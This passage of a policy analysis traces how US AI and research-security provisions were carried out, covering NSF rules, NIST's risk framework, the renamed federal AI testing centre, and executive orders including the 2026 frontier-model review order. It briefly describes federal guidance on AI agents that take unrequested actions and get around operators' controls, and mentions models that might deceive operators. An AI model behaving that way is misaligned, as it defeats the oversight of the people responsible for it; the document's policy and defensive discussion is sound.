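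NSF was slower with the other two sections. It announced the training rule and the rule on Confucius Institutes in the same month, almost three years after the act passed. NSF eventually gave each of the security provisions a rule that people could follow.

NSF now plans to go further and ban NSF-funded collaboration with "restricted entities" and their employees when the new manual takes effect, according to the University of California (2026). Researchers and their institutions would both have to certify compliance. The university warned that the government's lists of such entities can change mid-grant and generally name organizations but not their employees. FASEB credited NSF with some restraint because the draft states that open scientific exchange, such as speaking at an international conference, does not count as malign recruitment.

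### Why NSF carried out one set and not the other

The extra work is a poor explanation. NSF expects about 43,000 proposals a year and estimates that each takes 120 hours to prepare, or 5.16 million hours in total. A one-hour ethics statement would add less than 1 percent. A thoughtful statement might take a day, and reviewers would have to read it, so the burden could be several times larger. Most of the applicants' effort would also be wasted, since NSF funds only about 8,300 proposals a year. But NSF imposed security training even though it also takes time.

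The clarity of the requirements explains more. A researcher either belongs to a listed kind of programme or does not, and a university can check whether a gift exceeds $50,000, but whether a risk is "readily foreseeable" is a judgement that depends on who is looking and how far ahead. NSF's reviewers already find such judgements difficult. In a survey reported by the National Science Board, 96 percent of NSF staff thought it was clear how to assess a proposal's scientific merit, but little more than half said the same of its broader impacts.

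Still, Congress had foreseen this problem and told NSF to develop guidance for that reason. NSF also dealt with vague wording in its training rule. The draft required people to complete the training "within one year of proposal submission", and COGR complained that NSF officials had publicly given two conflicting readings, one counting back from the submission date and the other counting forward. NSF clarified the phrase and went ahead.

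Political support surely mattered. Members of both parties worried about Chinese access to American research, and the sections on foreign talent and training applied to every federal research agency, so NSF would have stood out if it had done nothing. The ethics mandate applied only to NSF, and its likely beneficiaries, members of the public whom a technology might one day harm, had no organization to press for it.

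But some provisions got into the 2024 manual without a national security rationale. NSF also carried out sections of the act that extended mentoring plans to graduate students and required yearly development plans for many students and young researchers. These requirements had modest political appeal, but they were easy to write down, since a mentoring plan is one page long and NSF already required one for postdoctoral researchers.

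NSF missed the deadline under President Biden, who had signed the act, and the consultation closed more than five weeks before President Trump took office, so the change of president cannot explain the original failure. The new administration may well explain why nothing happened afterwards. NSF said in a December 2025 notice that its interim policies would advance the administration's priorities. In the same notice, it removed references to inclusivity from the definition of scientific integrity, which suggests little interest in new social requirements.

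The two sets of provisions also differed in who was responsible for them inside NSF. The agency has a Chief of Research Security, whom the statute gives a role in judging what universities disclose. Ten heads of directorates and offices signed the letter on research ethics, which suggests broad goodwill but not that the mandate was any official's main job.

These factors probably combined. NSF had to invent the ethics requirement largely from scratch, no senior official was clearly responsible for it, and nothing happened when the deadline passed. By the time the agency had collected opinions, a new administration with other priorities was about to take office. NSF might have put a simpler instruction in the 2024 manual, where it could have stayed by default.

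### Authorized and appropriated money

Congress had funded the factory grants in advance, but for research it mostly set funding targets that later Congresses were free to ignore. The table gives the targets and the amounts actually provided for NSF and the Energy Department's Office of Science, which runs most of the department's basic research.

| Fiscal year | NSF, authorized ($bn) | NSF, appropriated ($bn) | Office of Science, authorized ($bn) | Office of Science, appropriated ($bn) |
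|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 10.7 | 8.4 |

Over the four years, NSF received just under 60 percent of its authorized budget, a shortfall of about $25 billion. The Office of Science received about 84 percent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards, received about $1.5 billion in 2024, roughly $200 million less than authorized.

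NSF's appropriations fell short of the act's targets early on, and the gap widened as the targets rose and the appropriations fell. Guston noted that the act's ambitions for research funding began to shrink soon after the Democrats lost the House in the November 2022 elections, although NSF still received a large increase for 2023. In 2024 Congress cut the agency's budget, even though the act had scheduled the agency's largest increase for that year.

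The shortfall could have been much worse if Congress had followed the Trump administration's request. The administration asked for $3.9 billion for NSF in 2026, and Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, according to Griffin (2026), in *NSF in June 2026*. But an appropriation does not protect individual projects. Griffin also reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting unit, ended 1,752 NSF grants in the spring of 2025.

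### Whether safety work fared worse than research

Most of NSF's losses were funding increases that Congress had authorized but never funded. The agency's ordinary work continued on a smaller scale, and it still makes thousands of grants a year. The ethics requirement never started, and in that sense it fared worse than research in general.

Lack of money is a poor excuse for this. The central duty was to revise some instructions, which costs an agency little more than staff time, and NSF revised them for research security on the same budget. The research grants in Section 10343 did need funds, and NSF might have run ReDDDoT for longer with a larger budget.

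A smaller budget could also weaken the requirement if it ever takes effect. Section 10343 relies partly on outside reviewers to notice risks that applicants have missed. Since December 2025, NSF has required only two reviews of a full proposal, and its own staff can do one of them. Griffin describes this as a cut from three reviewers to two. With fewer outside experts reading each proposal, a danger is more likely to go unnoticed.

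The research-security sections did better than research funding because NSF could require universities and researchers to do most of the work as a condition of their grants. Safety provisions as a group therefore did not fare worse. If Congress simply neglected safety when money was short, these sections should have stalled too.

### How the provisions score on the four tests

Section 10343 is in force, but it binds only NSF, so applicants have no duty under it until the agency acts. NSF has not carried out the section's main instruction. The section has no dedicated appropriation, though funding for ReDDDoT met part of one of its four requirements for a time. Congress has not amended the text, but its qualifiers meant that it never guaranteed much.

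The security sections pass more of the tests. They are in force, NSF has issued rules for them, and their requirements have stayed the same or expanded. But they have no dedicated appropriation, so the staff who check the disclosures depend on NSF's yearly budget. It is less clear how well NSF enforces the rules, since a certification is easy to collect and a researcher who is hiding a foreign contract may sign one anyway.

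## The federal AI testing centre: a safety body without a law of its own

NSF let its ethics mandate lapse, but NIST carried out a fairly similar instruction almost on time. That instruction came from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which was mainly meant to keep the United States ahead in AI research. Congress passed it as part of the defense authorization act for 2021, an annual bill that nearly always becomes law. NIST also houses the federal government's AI testing centre, which Congress has never established in law. The centre's name, tasks and leadership have all changed since 2023.

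### The framework Congress asked for

The 2020 act gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, less than four weeks after the deadline. It is a guide that organizations building or using AI can choose to follow, and it groups their work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applicants might put a manager in charge of the system, list the ways it could treat applicants unfairly, test for them, and then decide whether to fix the system or drop it.

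The instruction was easy to carry out because Congress asked for a single document and NIST had already written a similar voluntary framework for cybersecurity. Companies had little reason to oppose the new framework because it was also voluntary, and some could use it to reassure their customers. NIST needed no new office, and a published framework stays available even if the agency's budget falls. NSF, by contrast, would have had to ask tens of thousands of applicants a year for something new.

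The voluntary design also limits what the framework can achieve. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and about 25 other organizations cited the framework's "widespread adoption" in a letter to Congress as evidence of NIST's usefulness. But they were asking for more NIST funding, and wide adoption does not show that the adopters' AI systems became safer.

### An institute without a statute

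The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The institute was to build evaluation tools, test AI models and their safeguards, issue guidance on AI safety and do technical research. Companies took part voluntarily.

An office created without its own law is, like an executive order, easy for the next administration to undo. It also starts without an authorized budget, so the institute's supporters had to look for money elsewhere.

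In January 2024, four senators, two from each party, asked appropriators for $10 million to establish the AI Safety Institute, according to Akin's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). That April, more than 80 organizations signed a letter asking Congress to meet NIST's $48 million request for AI work in fiscal year 2025 and expressing concern about cuts in the most recent budget. The signatories included Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which helped organize the letter.

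The institute received $10 million in July 2024 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' computer systems. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* justified the grant partly on the ground that agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI before using it. This was a reasonable use of the fund, but the grant was for a particular project, and a testing body has to pay its engineers every year.

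Congress gave NIST $857.2 million for laboratory research in 2025, the same as in 2024 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*), so any extra money for AI had to come out of other research.

### Floors and ceilings

The explanatory statement that came with the 2026 spending law listed "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to $10,000,000" for the centre, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

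"No less than" sets a minimum for NIST's total AI spending, while "up to" sets only a maximum for the centre's share. If NIST spent $58 million on AI in 2026, it would meet the minimum whether it gave the centre $10 million, $3 million or nothing. If it had to make savings, it could cut its total AI spending by only $3 million, but it could move all of the centre's money to other AI projects at any time.

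Explanatory statements are not law in themselves, but Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress directed agencies to follow this one. Agencies also needed the appropriations committees' approval to cut any programme it listed. This makes the floor more binding than usual. It probably helps the centre less, because NIST can follow an "up to" instruction while spending very little.

NIST seems to have given the centre about as much money as it was allowed. In June 2026 Gates and Szakal put the centre's budget at $11.0 million, slightly above the $10 million ceiling, perhaps because NIST also counts some other money. So the ceiling has mainly limited the centre's growth. It equals about 1.2 percent of NIST's laboratory funding for 2026.

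The Trump administration then asked for a large increase in the centre's budget, to $28.0 million for 2027, while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Gates and Szakal describe the purpose of the increase as "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", along with testing for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats.

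The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill includes $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories, even less than the administration requested. If NIST gave the centre $28 million of that, funding for its other laboratory work would fall by about 16 percent from 2026, so some people inside the agency would strongly oppose the increase.

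The Senate's version provides $81.06 billion for all the departments and agencies it covers. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents support for AI research at NIST and other science agencies as a way "to enhance American competitiveness".

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Trump administration left the institute out of its delegation to an AI summit in Paris in early 2025. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities. Within days the administration had dropped "safety" from the planned name, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).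 NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI.

| Area | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | AI models and their safeguards | Capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Guidance | AI safety and risk management | Security of AI systems, and help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
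| Foreign AI | No separate task in the 2024 funding announcement | Assess rivals' systems, look for hidden backdoors and track international competition |
| Work abroad | Engage with other governments | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of US technology and seek US dominance of AI standards |

The Commerce Department made these changes by announcement, with no vote in Congress. The centre kept its core task of testing powerful models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It lost its general responsibility for AI safety, which could have covered harms with no obvious link to national security, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. Officials can also cite the word "demonstrable" as a reason to set aside risks that only future models might pose.

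Some of the rhetoric changed more than the substance did. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as saying of AI, "we're not going to regulate it", though the institute had never had the power to regulate.

By October 2026 the administration had renamed the centre again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This followed the federal government's wider switch from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly the same as those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

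### Leadership, publication and the White House

In November 2026, the Associated Press described a centre in some trouble (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

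The centre had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, whose models such a centre would test, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The most serious allegation concerned the centre's independence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others thought closer contact with the president might bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

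The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, and neither confirmed nor denied its reporting line. It said in a statement that President Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned his science advisers to write a report on risks, and would ensure continued US leadership "for the benefit of the American people".

An informal reporting line probably breaks no law, because no statute specifies whom the centre answers to or requires it to publish anything. Legislators can ask why the reports stopped, but they cannot point to a legal duty that the centre has failed to perform. The anonymous account could be incomplete, but the evidence for the turnover of directors and the missing reports does not depend on it.

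The centre has stopped publishing model assessments, but it still publishes other work. Earlier in 2026 it had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both from Chinese companies. In October it joined two other federal agencies, the NSA and CISA, in issuing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that get around the operator's controls. It recommends that companies monitor for such behaviour, keep evidence, shut the activity down, and strengthen containment before restarting the agents. It also recommends that they notify the government and share information publicly.

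On 24 November, about two weeks after the Associated Press story, the centre published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability an AI system gives its users, for instance to carry out an attack. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

### The bill to put the centre into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June 2026. The bill would add the centre to the National AI Initiative Act under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Commerce Department could then no longer drop the centre's statutory duties by announcement. The House Science Committee (2026) set a deadline of 60 days after enactment to establish the centre.

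The centre would study powerful AI systems, help write voluntary standards and track risks from foreign AI. Testing would be voluntary for companies, and the centre could not regulate them, according to Modern Action, a site that summarizes legislation.

The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June. Members added work on standards for AI agents, research into how AI systems reach their outputs, and monitoring of AI that carries out AI research by itself. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, withdrew an amendment on child safety assessments.

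Funding was the main unresolved question. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 ceiling but less than the $28 million the president requested for 2027. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He withdrew that amendment and another that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but did not want the funding level to "undermine future progress on the bill".

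Even the $20 million would depend on later appropriations. The section giving the centre its new legal basis would also expire five years after enactment, according to PolicyRisk. Supporters would then need to pass another law or go back to relying on the executive branch.

The committee had approved a similar bill in September 2024, with endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but it never became law. Under that bill, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), the centre's stated purpose was to ensure US leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The 2026 bill keeps the language about leadership and evaluation but omits the reference to robustness, resilience and safety.

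In April 2026 Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced *H. R. 8516* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), an AI bill much broader than the June bill that would also write the centre into law. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan are drafting a framework that would both establish the centre in law and preempt many state AI laws. Modern Action records no action on the June bill since the committee's vote, and the centre still has no statute.

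### Adaptation or decline

One view is that the centre survived because it took on competitiveness aims. A new administration that disliked the language of AI safety could easily have closed an office its predecessor had created without Congress. It kept the office and later asked to more than double the office's budget, while proposing to cut NIST as a whole. When the administration announced the renaming, MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The group wants more government work on AI risk, so it had reason to object if it thought the mission was lost.

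The centre's supporters had always presented it as good for industry, which made the 2025 shift in emphasis towards competitiveness easier. The 2024 letter to Congress described funding for NIST as essential to "America's technological leadership", and the 2026 letter repeated the sentence.

The other view is that the office survived while its safety work shrank. Evidence for this view includes the narrower task list, the missing assessments and the loss of two directors in four months. The centre also acquired duties, such as opposing foreign regulation, that have little to do with preventing harm and could conflict with it. A centre that helps American companies sell AI abroad has some reason not to publish an unflattering report about an American model.

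The competitiveness aims probably explain why the centre still exists, but the evidence is mixed on whether all of its safety work has shrunk. Its guidance on AI agents that escape their operators' control addresses a central worry of AI safety researchers and goes beyond the examples of risk in the 2025 task list. The decline is clearest in public reporting on particular models. The centre may still be testing American models and giving the results to their developers or the White House, which could prevent some harm, but outsiders cannot tell how much testing it does or whether anyone acts on the results.

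The centre's history also does not show that adopting competitiveness aims was enough to protect it. Its tasks have stayed almost the same since June 2025, yet most of the trouble with its leadership and publications came in 2026. A statute could have required the centre to publish its assessments, and an appropriation that set a minimum could have made its budget more secure.

### The framework and the centre on the four tests

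| Provision | In force | Money | Carried out | Original substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write the AI Risk Management Framework | Yes, for NIST; companies may ignore the framework | Shares in a floor of $55 million for NIST's AI work in 2026 | Yes, in January 2023 | Kept, though it was always voluntary |
| Federal AI testing centre | No statute; exists at the executive branch's discretion | Yes, but with a ceiling of $10 million and no floor in 2026 | Partly; guidance continues, but published model assessments had stopped by August 2026 | Narrowed from AI safety in general to security and competition |

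The framework does better on every test, but Congress also asked for much less. NIST could finish and publish the framework, whereas the centre has to keep testing new models as companies develop them. The centre therefore needs money and political support every year, and no law protects it when either runs short.

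## Executive orders that joined AI leadership to safety duties

Presidents, rather than Congress, created several safety measures, including the federal testing centre. Since 2019, presidents of both parties have signed executive orders that promote American leadership in AI and also create safety duties. Bundling the two is easy in an executive order because the president doesn't need a coalition in Congress to issue it, but the next president can also revoke it without Congress.

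### How far agencies carried out the early orders

Agencies often fail to carry out AI orders even when nobody revokes them. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (Stanford HAI, 2022), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho examined two orders from President Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The 2019 order promoted AI research and told agencies to explain how they might regulate AI. The 2020 order set principles for trustworthy AI in government and told agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses.

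The researchers divided the three texts line by line into 45 requirements. They then searched for public evidence that the responsible agency had met each one, and looked for documents such as the inventories from more than 200 agencies. They could verify compliance with fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. They also found that 88 percent of the agencies they examined had not provided a plan identifying their authority to regulate AI, and roughly half or more had not filed an inventory.

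This method probably understates compliance, because an agency can do what a president asked without publishing anything. This is less of a problem for the inventories, which agencies were supposed to make public. Some agencies without an inventory were demonstrably using machine learning. The researchers blamed a lack of leadership and capacity, both within agencies and nationally.

President Biden's Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, was much more ambitious. It combined measures for innovation, competition and leadership with others on privacy, discrimination and job losses, according to the summary in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. In *By the Numbers* (2023), Stanford HAI counted 150 requirements in the order, and it set up a public tracker to follow them.

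Early compliance was much better than under previous orders. In January 2024 the White House reported that agencies had completed every action due within 90 days, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The White House listed nearly 30 completed tasks, three of them ahead of schedule. That was the government's account of its own work, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) also found swift progress and more openness than before. Close attention from the White House, which published five progress reports in the order's first year, probably helped.

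The independent record is incomplete, however. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* relied on public information, as Lawrence, Cui and Ho had. The status of the requirements was last updated on 18 June 2024, and the tracker closed after President Trump revoked the order, so its count omits the order's last seven months. In October 2024, the White House claimed that agencies had completed more than 100 actions on schedule.

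### What the revocation did

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Agencies no longer had to finish the order's remaining tasks, but the revocation did not automatically cancel the guidance, rules and agreements they had already produced. Trump addressed those three days later in Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Section 5, which Counsel Stack reproduces, directed officials to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under Order 14110. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of American AI dominance.

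So the new administration could decide on each measure separately. It dropped the main duty on companies, rewrote the rules for agencies, promised stricter DNA screening and kept the research computing programme.

### Company reporting

Order 14110 based its main duty on companies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing very powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

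In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had begun using these powers. That September the department proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order, and after that nothing required it to continue.

The number of early reports understates the loss. Few if any models had passed the main threshold when Biden signed the order, but the reporting duty would have reached more companies as they trained larger models. Congress could have preserved the duty by writing it into a statute. No equivalent federal duty has replaced it, and the model reviews that Trump introduced in 2026 are formally voluntary.

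### Agencies' own use of AI

The rules for agencies lasted better. Under Executive Order 14110, the White House budget office issued memo M-24-10 in March 2024, which required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish compliance plans and put safeguards on risky systems. The Federation of American Scientists describes the memo as a government-wide framework with risk assessments, transparency requirements and a waiver process.

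Many agencies had at least set up internal bodies to govern AI by the time of the revocation. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found 42 compliance plans, 37 of which cited such a body. Stanford RegLab, a partner in the study, reported that agencies' funding requests varied widely. Compliance plans only describe what agencies intend to do, and these numbers do not measure how well agencies tested their AI systems.

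Order 14179 told the budget office to revise the memo within 60 days. The office replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which kept much of its structure:

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that affects safety or people's rights | A single category of "high-impact" AI |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | April 2026 |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight | Required | Required |
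| Discrimination | Agencies must assess and reduce it | No separate requirement |
| People affected by a decision | Notice, human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out | Human review and appeal, but no general duty to give notice or an opt-out |
| If an agency cannot comply | Stop using the system or obtain a waiver | The same, with an exemption for some pilot projects |

Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to flag possibly fraudulent claims. Under either memo, it must test the system, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Under M-24-10, it also had to check whether the system wrongly flagged some racial groups more often, and to tell people when the AI had contributed to a refusal. Dropping the notice requirement also weakens the right to appeal, because people who do not know that software influenced a decision are less likely to appeal it.

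The new memo gave agencies another 16 months to apply the safeguards and narrowed what the safeguards covered. Still, the administration could have asked for much less. One reason it did not may be that the AI in Government Act requires the budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, whether or not an executive order remains in force. The administration also wanted agencies to adopt more AI, and basic testing helps officials avoid embarrassing failures.

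### DNA screening, talent and computing

Companies that make synthetic DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Order 14110 required the White House science office to write a framework for this screening, which it published in April 2024. Researchers with federal grants would have to buy from companies that followed the framework. Because this was a condition on public money, a company that sold only to private customers could ignore the framework.

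President Trump supported the idea. In a May 2025 order on the safety of biological research, he told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to add penalties. A researcher who broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan also endorsed mandatory screening for institutions with federal funding. But the science office missed its August deadline, which left universities and DNA companies waiting to learn what rules they would have to follow.

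The order's measures to widen access to computing survived the change of administration. The order directed the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models from agencies and companies. The pilot opened in January 2024. The Trump administration kept it, the AI Action Plan endorsed it, and in 2025 the foundation began looking for an organization to run a permanent version. The pilot suited both administrations because it helped American researchers without restricting any company.

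The talent measures had mixed results. Order 14110 encouraged the Department of Homeland Security to continue modernising the H-1B visa, which many foreign engineers use. The department's final rule took effect on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump revoked the order. The rule survived, but in September Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new H-1B petitions, which offset much of the rule's benefit to employers. His administration also replaced Biden's drive to recruit AI staff into government with its own programme, the United States Tech Force.

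Company reporting was the only one of these measures that imposed a direct duty on AI developers, and it disappeared entirely. The others helped researchers, governed agencies or attached a condition to federal money.

### Federal land for data centres

Biden signed Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It offered AI companies land with access to electricity, which they badly needed. The Departments of Defense and Energy were each to find at least three federal sites and lease them to companies that would build data centres at their own expense. Agencies were to speed up permits for the projects.

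In return, a developer had to bring enough new clean power for the data centre and meet labour standards. It also had to follow security standards for its buildings, equipment and AI models, and help assess the national security risks of models developed on the site. A company that built on private land would have faced none of these conditions, so the order's reach depended on how much companies wanted the sites.

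Trump left Order 14141 in place on his first day, and his administration pursued much the same policy for six months. In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites. On 23 July Trump revoked the order and replaced it with a new one on data-centre permitting. HSToday reports that the new order directed the Departments of Energy, Interior and Defense to authorise projects on federal land, widened exemptions from environmental review and promoted the use of old industrial and contaminated sites. The next day the Energy Department chose four of its sites for development.

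| Term | Order 14141 (January 2025) | July 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Leases at selected Defense and Energy sites | Kept, with a role for Interior as well |
| Permits | Faster reviews | Faster reviews with broader environmental exemptions |
| Power | New clean power for each data centre | No clean-power condition; support extends to gas, coal and nuclear equipment |
| Security of the site and its models | Standards that developers must follow | No counterpart |
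| Evaluation of models | Developers help assess national security risks | No counterpart |

The July order's new environmental provisions include a presumption that federal support below 50 percent does not by itself bring a data centre under the main environmental review law. This goes further than the similar 10 percent test in the 2024 exemption for chip factories.

HSToday describes the revoked order as having placed "climate and DEI constraints" on construction. The order's security and evaluation conditions were neither, and they arguably suited an administration that worried about Chinese theft of American technology. Bundling hurt them because they shared an order with climate policies that Trump opposed. He revoked the whole order and restated only the parts he wanted in its replacement, which left these conditions out.

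Timing also mattered, because no company appears to have signed a lease under Biden's terms before July. If one had, the conditions would have been part of a contract, and the government would have had to renegotiate them or wait for the lease to end. Contract terms can still be dropped, as Intel's milestones were, but the government had to reach an agreement with Intel to do that.

### The June 2026 order on frontier models

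The Trump administration took up AI safety again after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. Officials drafted an order on government access to the most powerful models. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled the ceremony hours before. According to Fortune (2026), he said the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

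He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. According to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026), the main change cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. Concerns about competitiveness weakened the safety measure before it took effect, much as they do when legislators negotiate over a bill.

The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is Order 14409. It opens by promising not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Its third section sets up a review process with several steps:

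- Several agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code security, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may ask whether a model it is building meets that standard.
- If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
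- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

Suppose a company wants to give a new model to selected banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. It could let the government examine the model from 1 September. The agencies would have a month to find dangerous abilities before the banks received it, and the banks would have another month to fix weaknesses in their systems before the public release. But the company could refuse the examination, allow only a week for it, or release the model on schedule even if the government raised concerns. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval.

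The order is also narrow. Its classified test covers cyber capabilities, while Biden's reporting duty covered the results of safety tests more generally. The review section does not require the government to check whether a model could help with biological weapons or tends to deceive its operators.

Other parts of Order 14409 help defenders more directly. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools. The order supplies no new money. All of this work is "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the budget office was to check whether existing grant programmes had funds to spare.

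### What binds the companies

Companies have readily accepted the reviews. OpenAI promised within days to give the government early access to its covered models. Tillipman thinks companies agreed partly because they could help write the framework and use it to argue against a mandatory one, and partly because the large developers already sell to the government and want to sell more.

She describes how a voluntary review could become a condition of that business. Congress could require it in a purchasing law, the president could order agencies to add it to their contracts, or individual officials could give better marks to bidders that take part. Agencies already work this way in other areas. The Energy Department treats compliance with the administration's "unbiased AI" principles as material to whether a supplier wins a contract and is paid, and extends the clause to subcontractors. FedRAMP,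 the government's security programme for cloud services, began as guidance from the budget office and became a practical requirement for selling to agencies before Congress made it law.

This is a plausible forecast, but Tillipman made it in June, before the framework existed. The more immediate pressure came from export controls. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed the models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release in early July, according to an Axios report the Center cites.

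The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The OpenAI case supports this argument, since the company delayed a planned public launch to wait for the government's agreement. There is less evidence that every new model now needs permission. The Center acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and Anthropic had publicly released a newer Fable model by November.

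Anthropic had a separate dispute with the Defense Department, which tried to designate the company a supply-chain risk. A court temporarily blocked the designation and a government-wide order to stop using the company's technology. Other developers could see that defying the government might be expensive, and this probably influenced them more than the text of Order 14409. Such pressure can make companies cooperate, but they learn little from it about which safety measures would satisfy the government. Officials can also relax it for reasons unrelated to safety.

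### A framework that the public cannot read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026 but refused to disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reviewed it on 13 October.

The NSA has taken a leading role in the testing. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director would not identify the participating companies. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the civilian federal testing centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order, although internal testing continued. This may explain the missing reports that members of Congress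 asked about in August.

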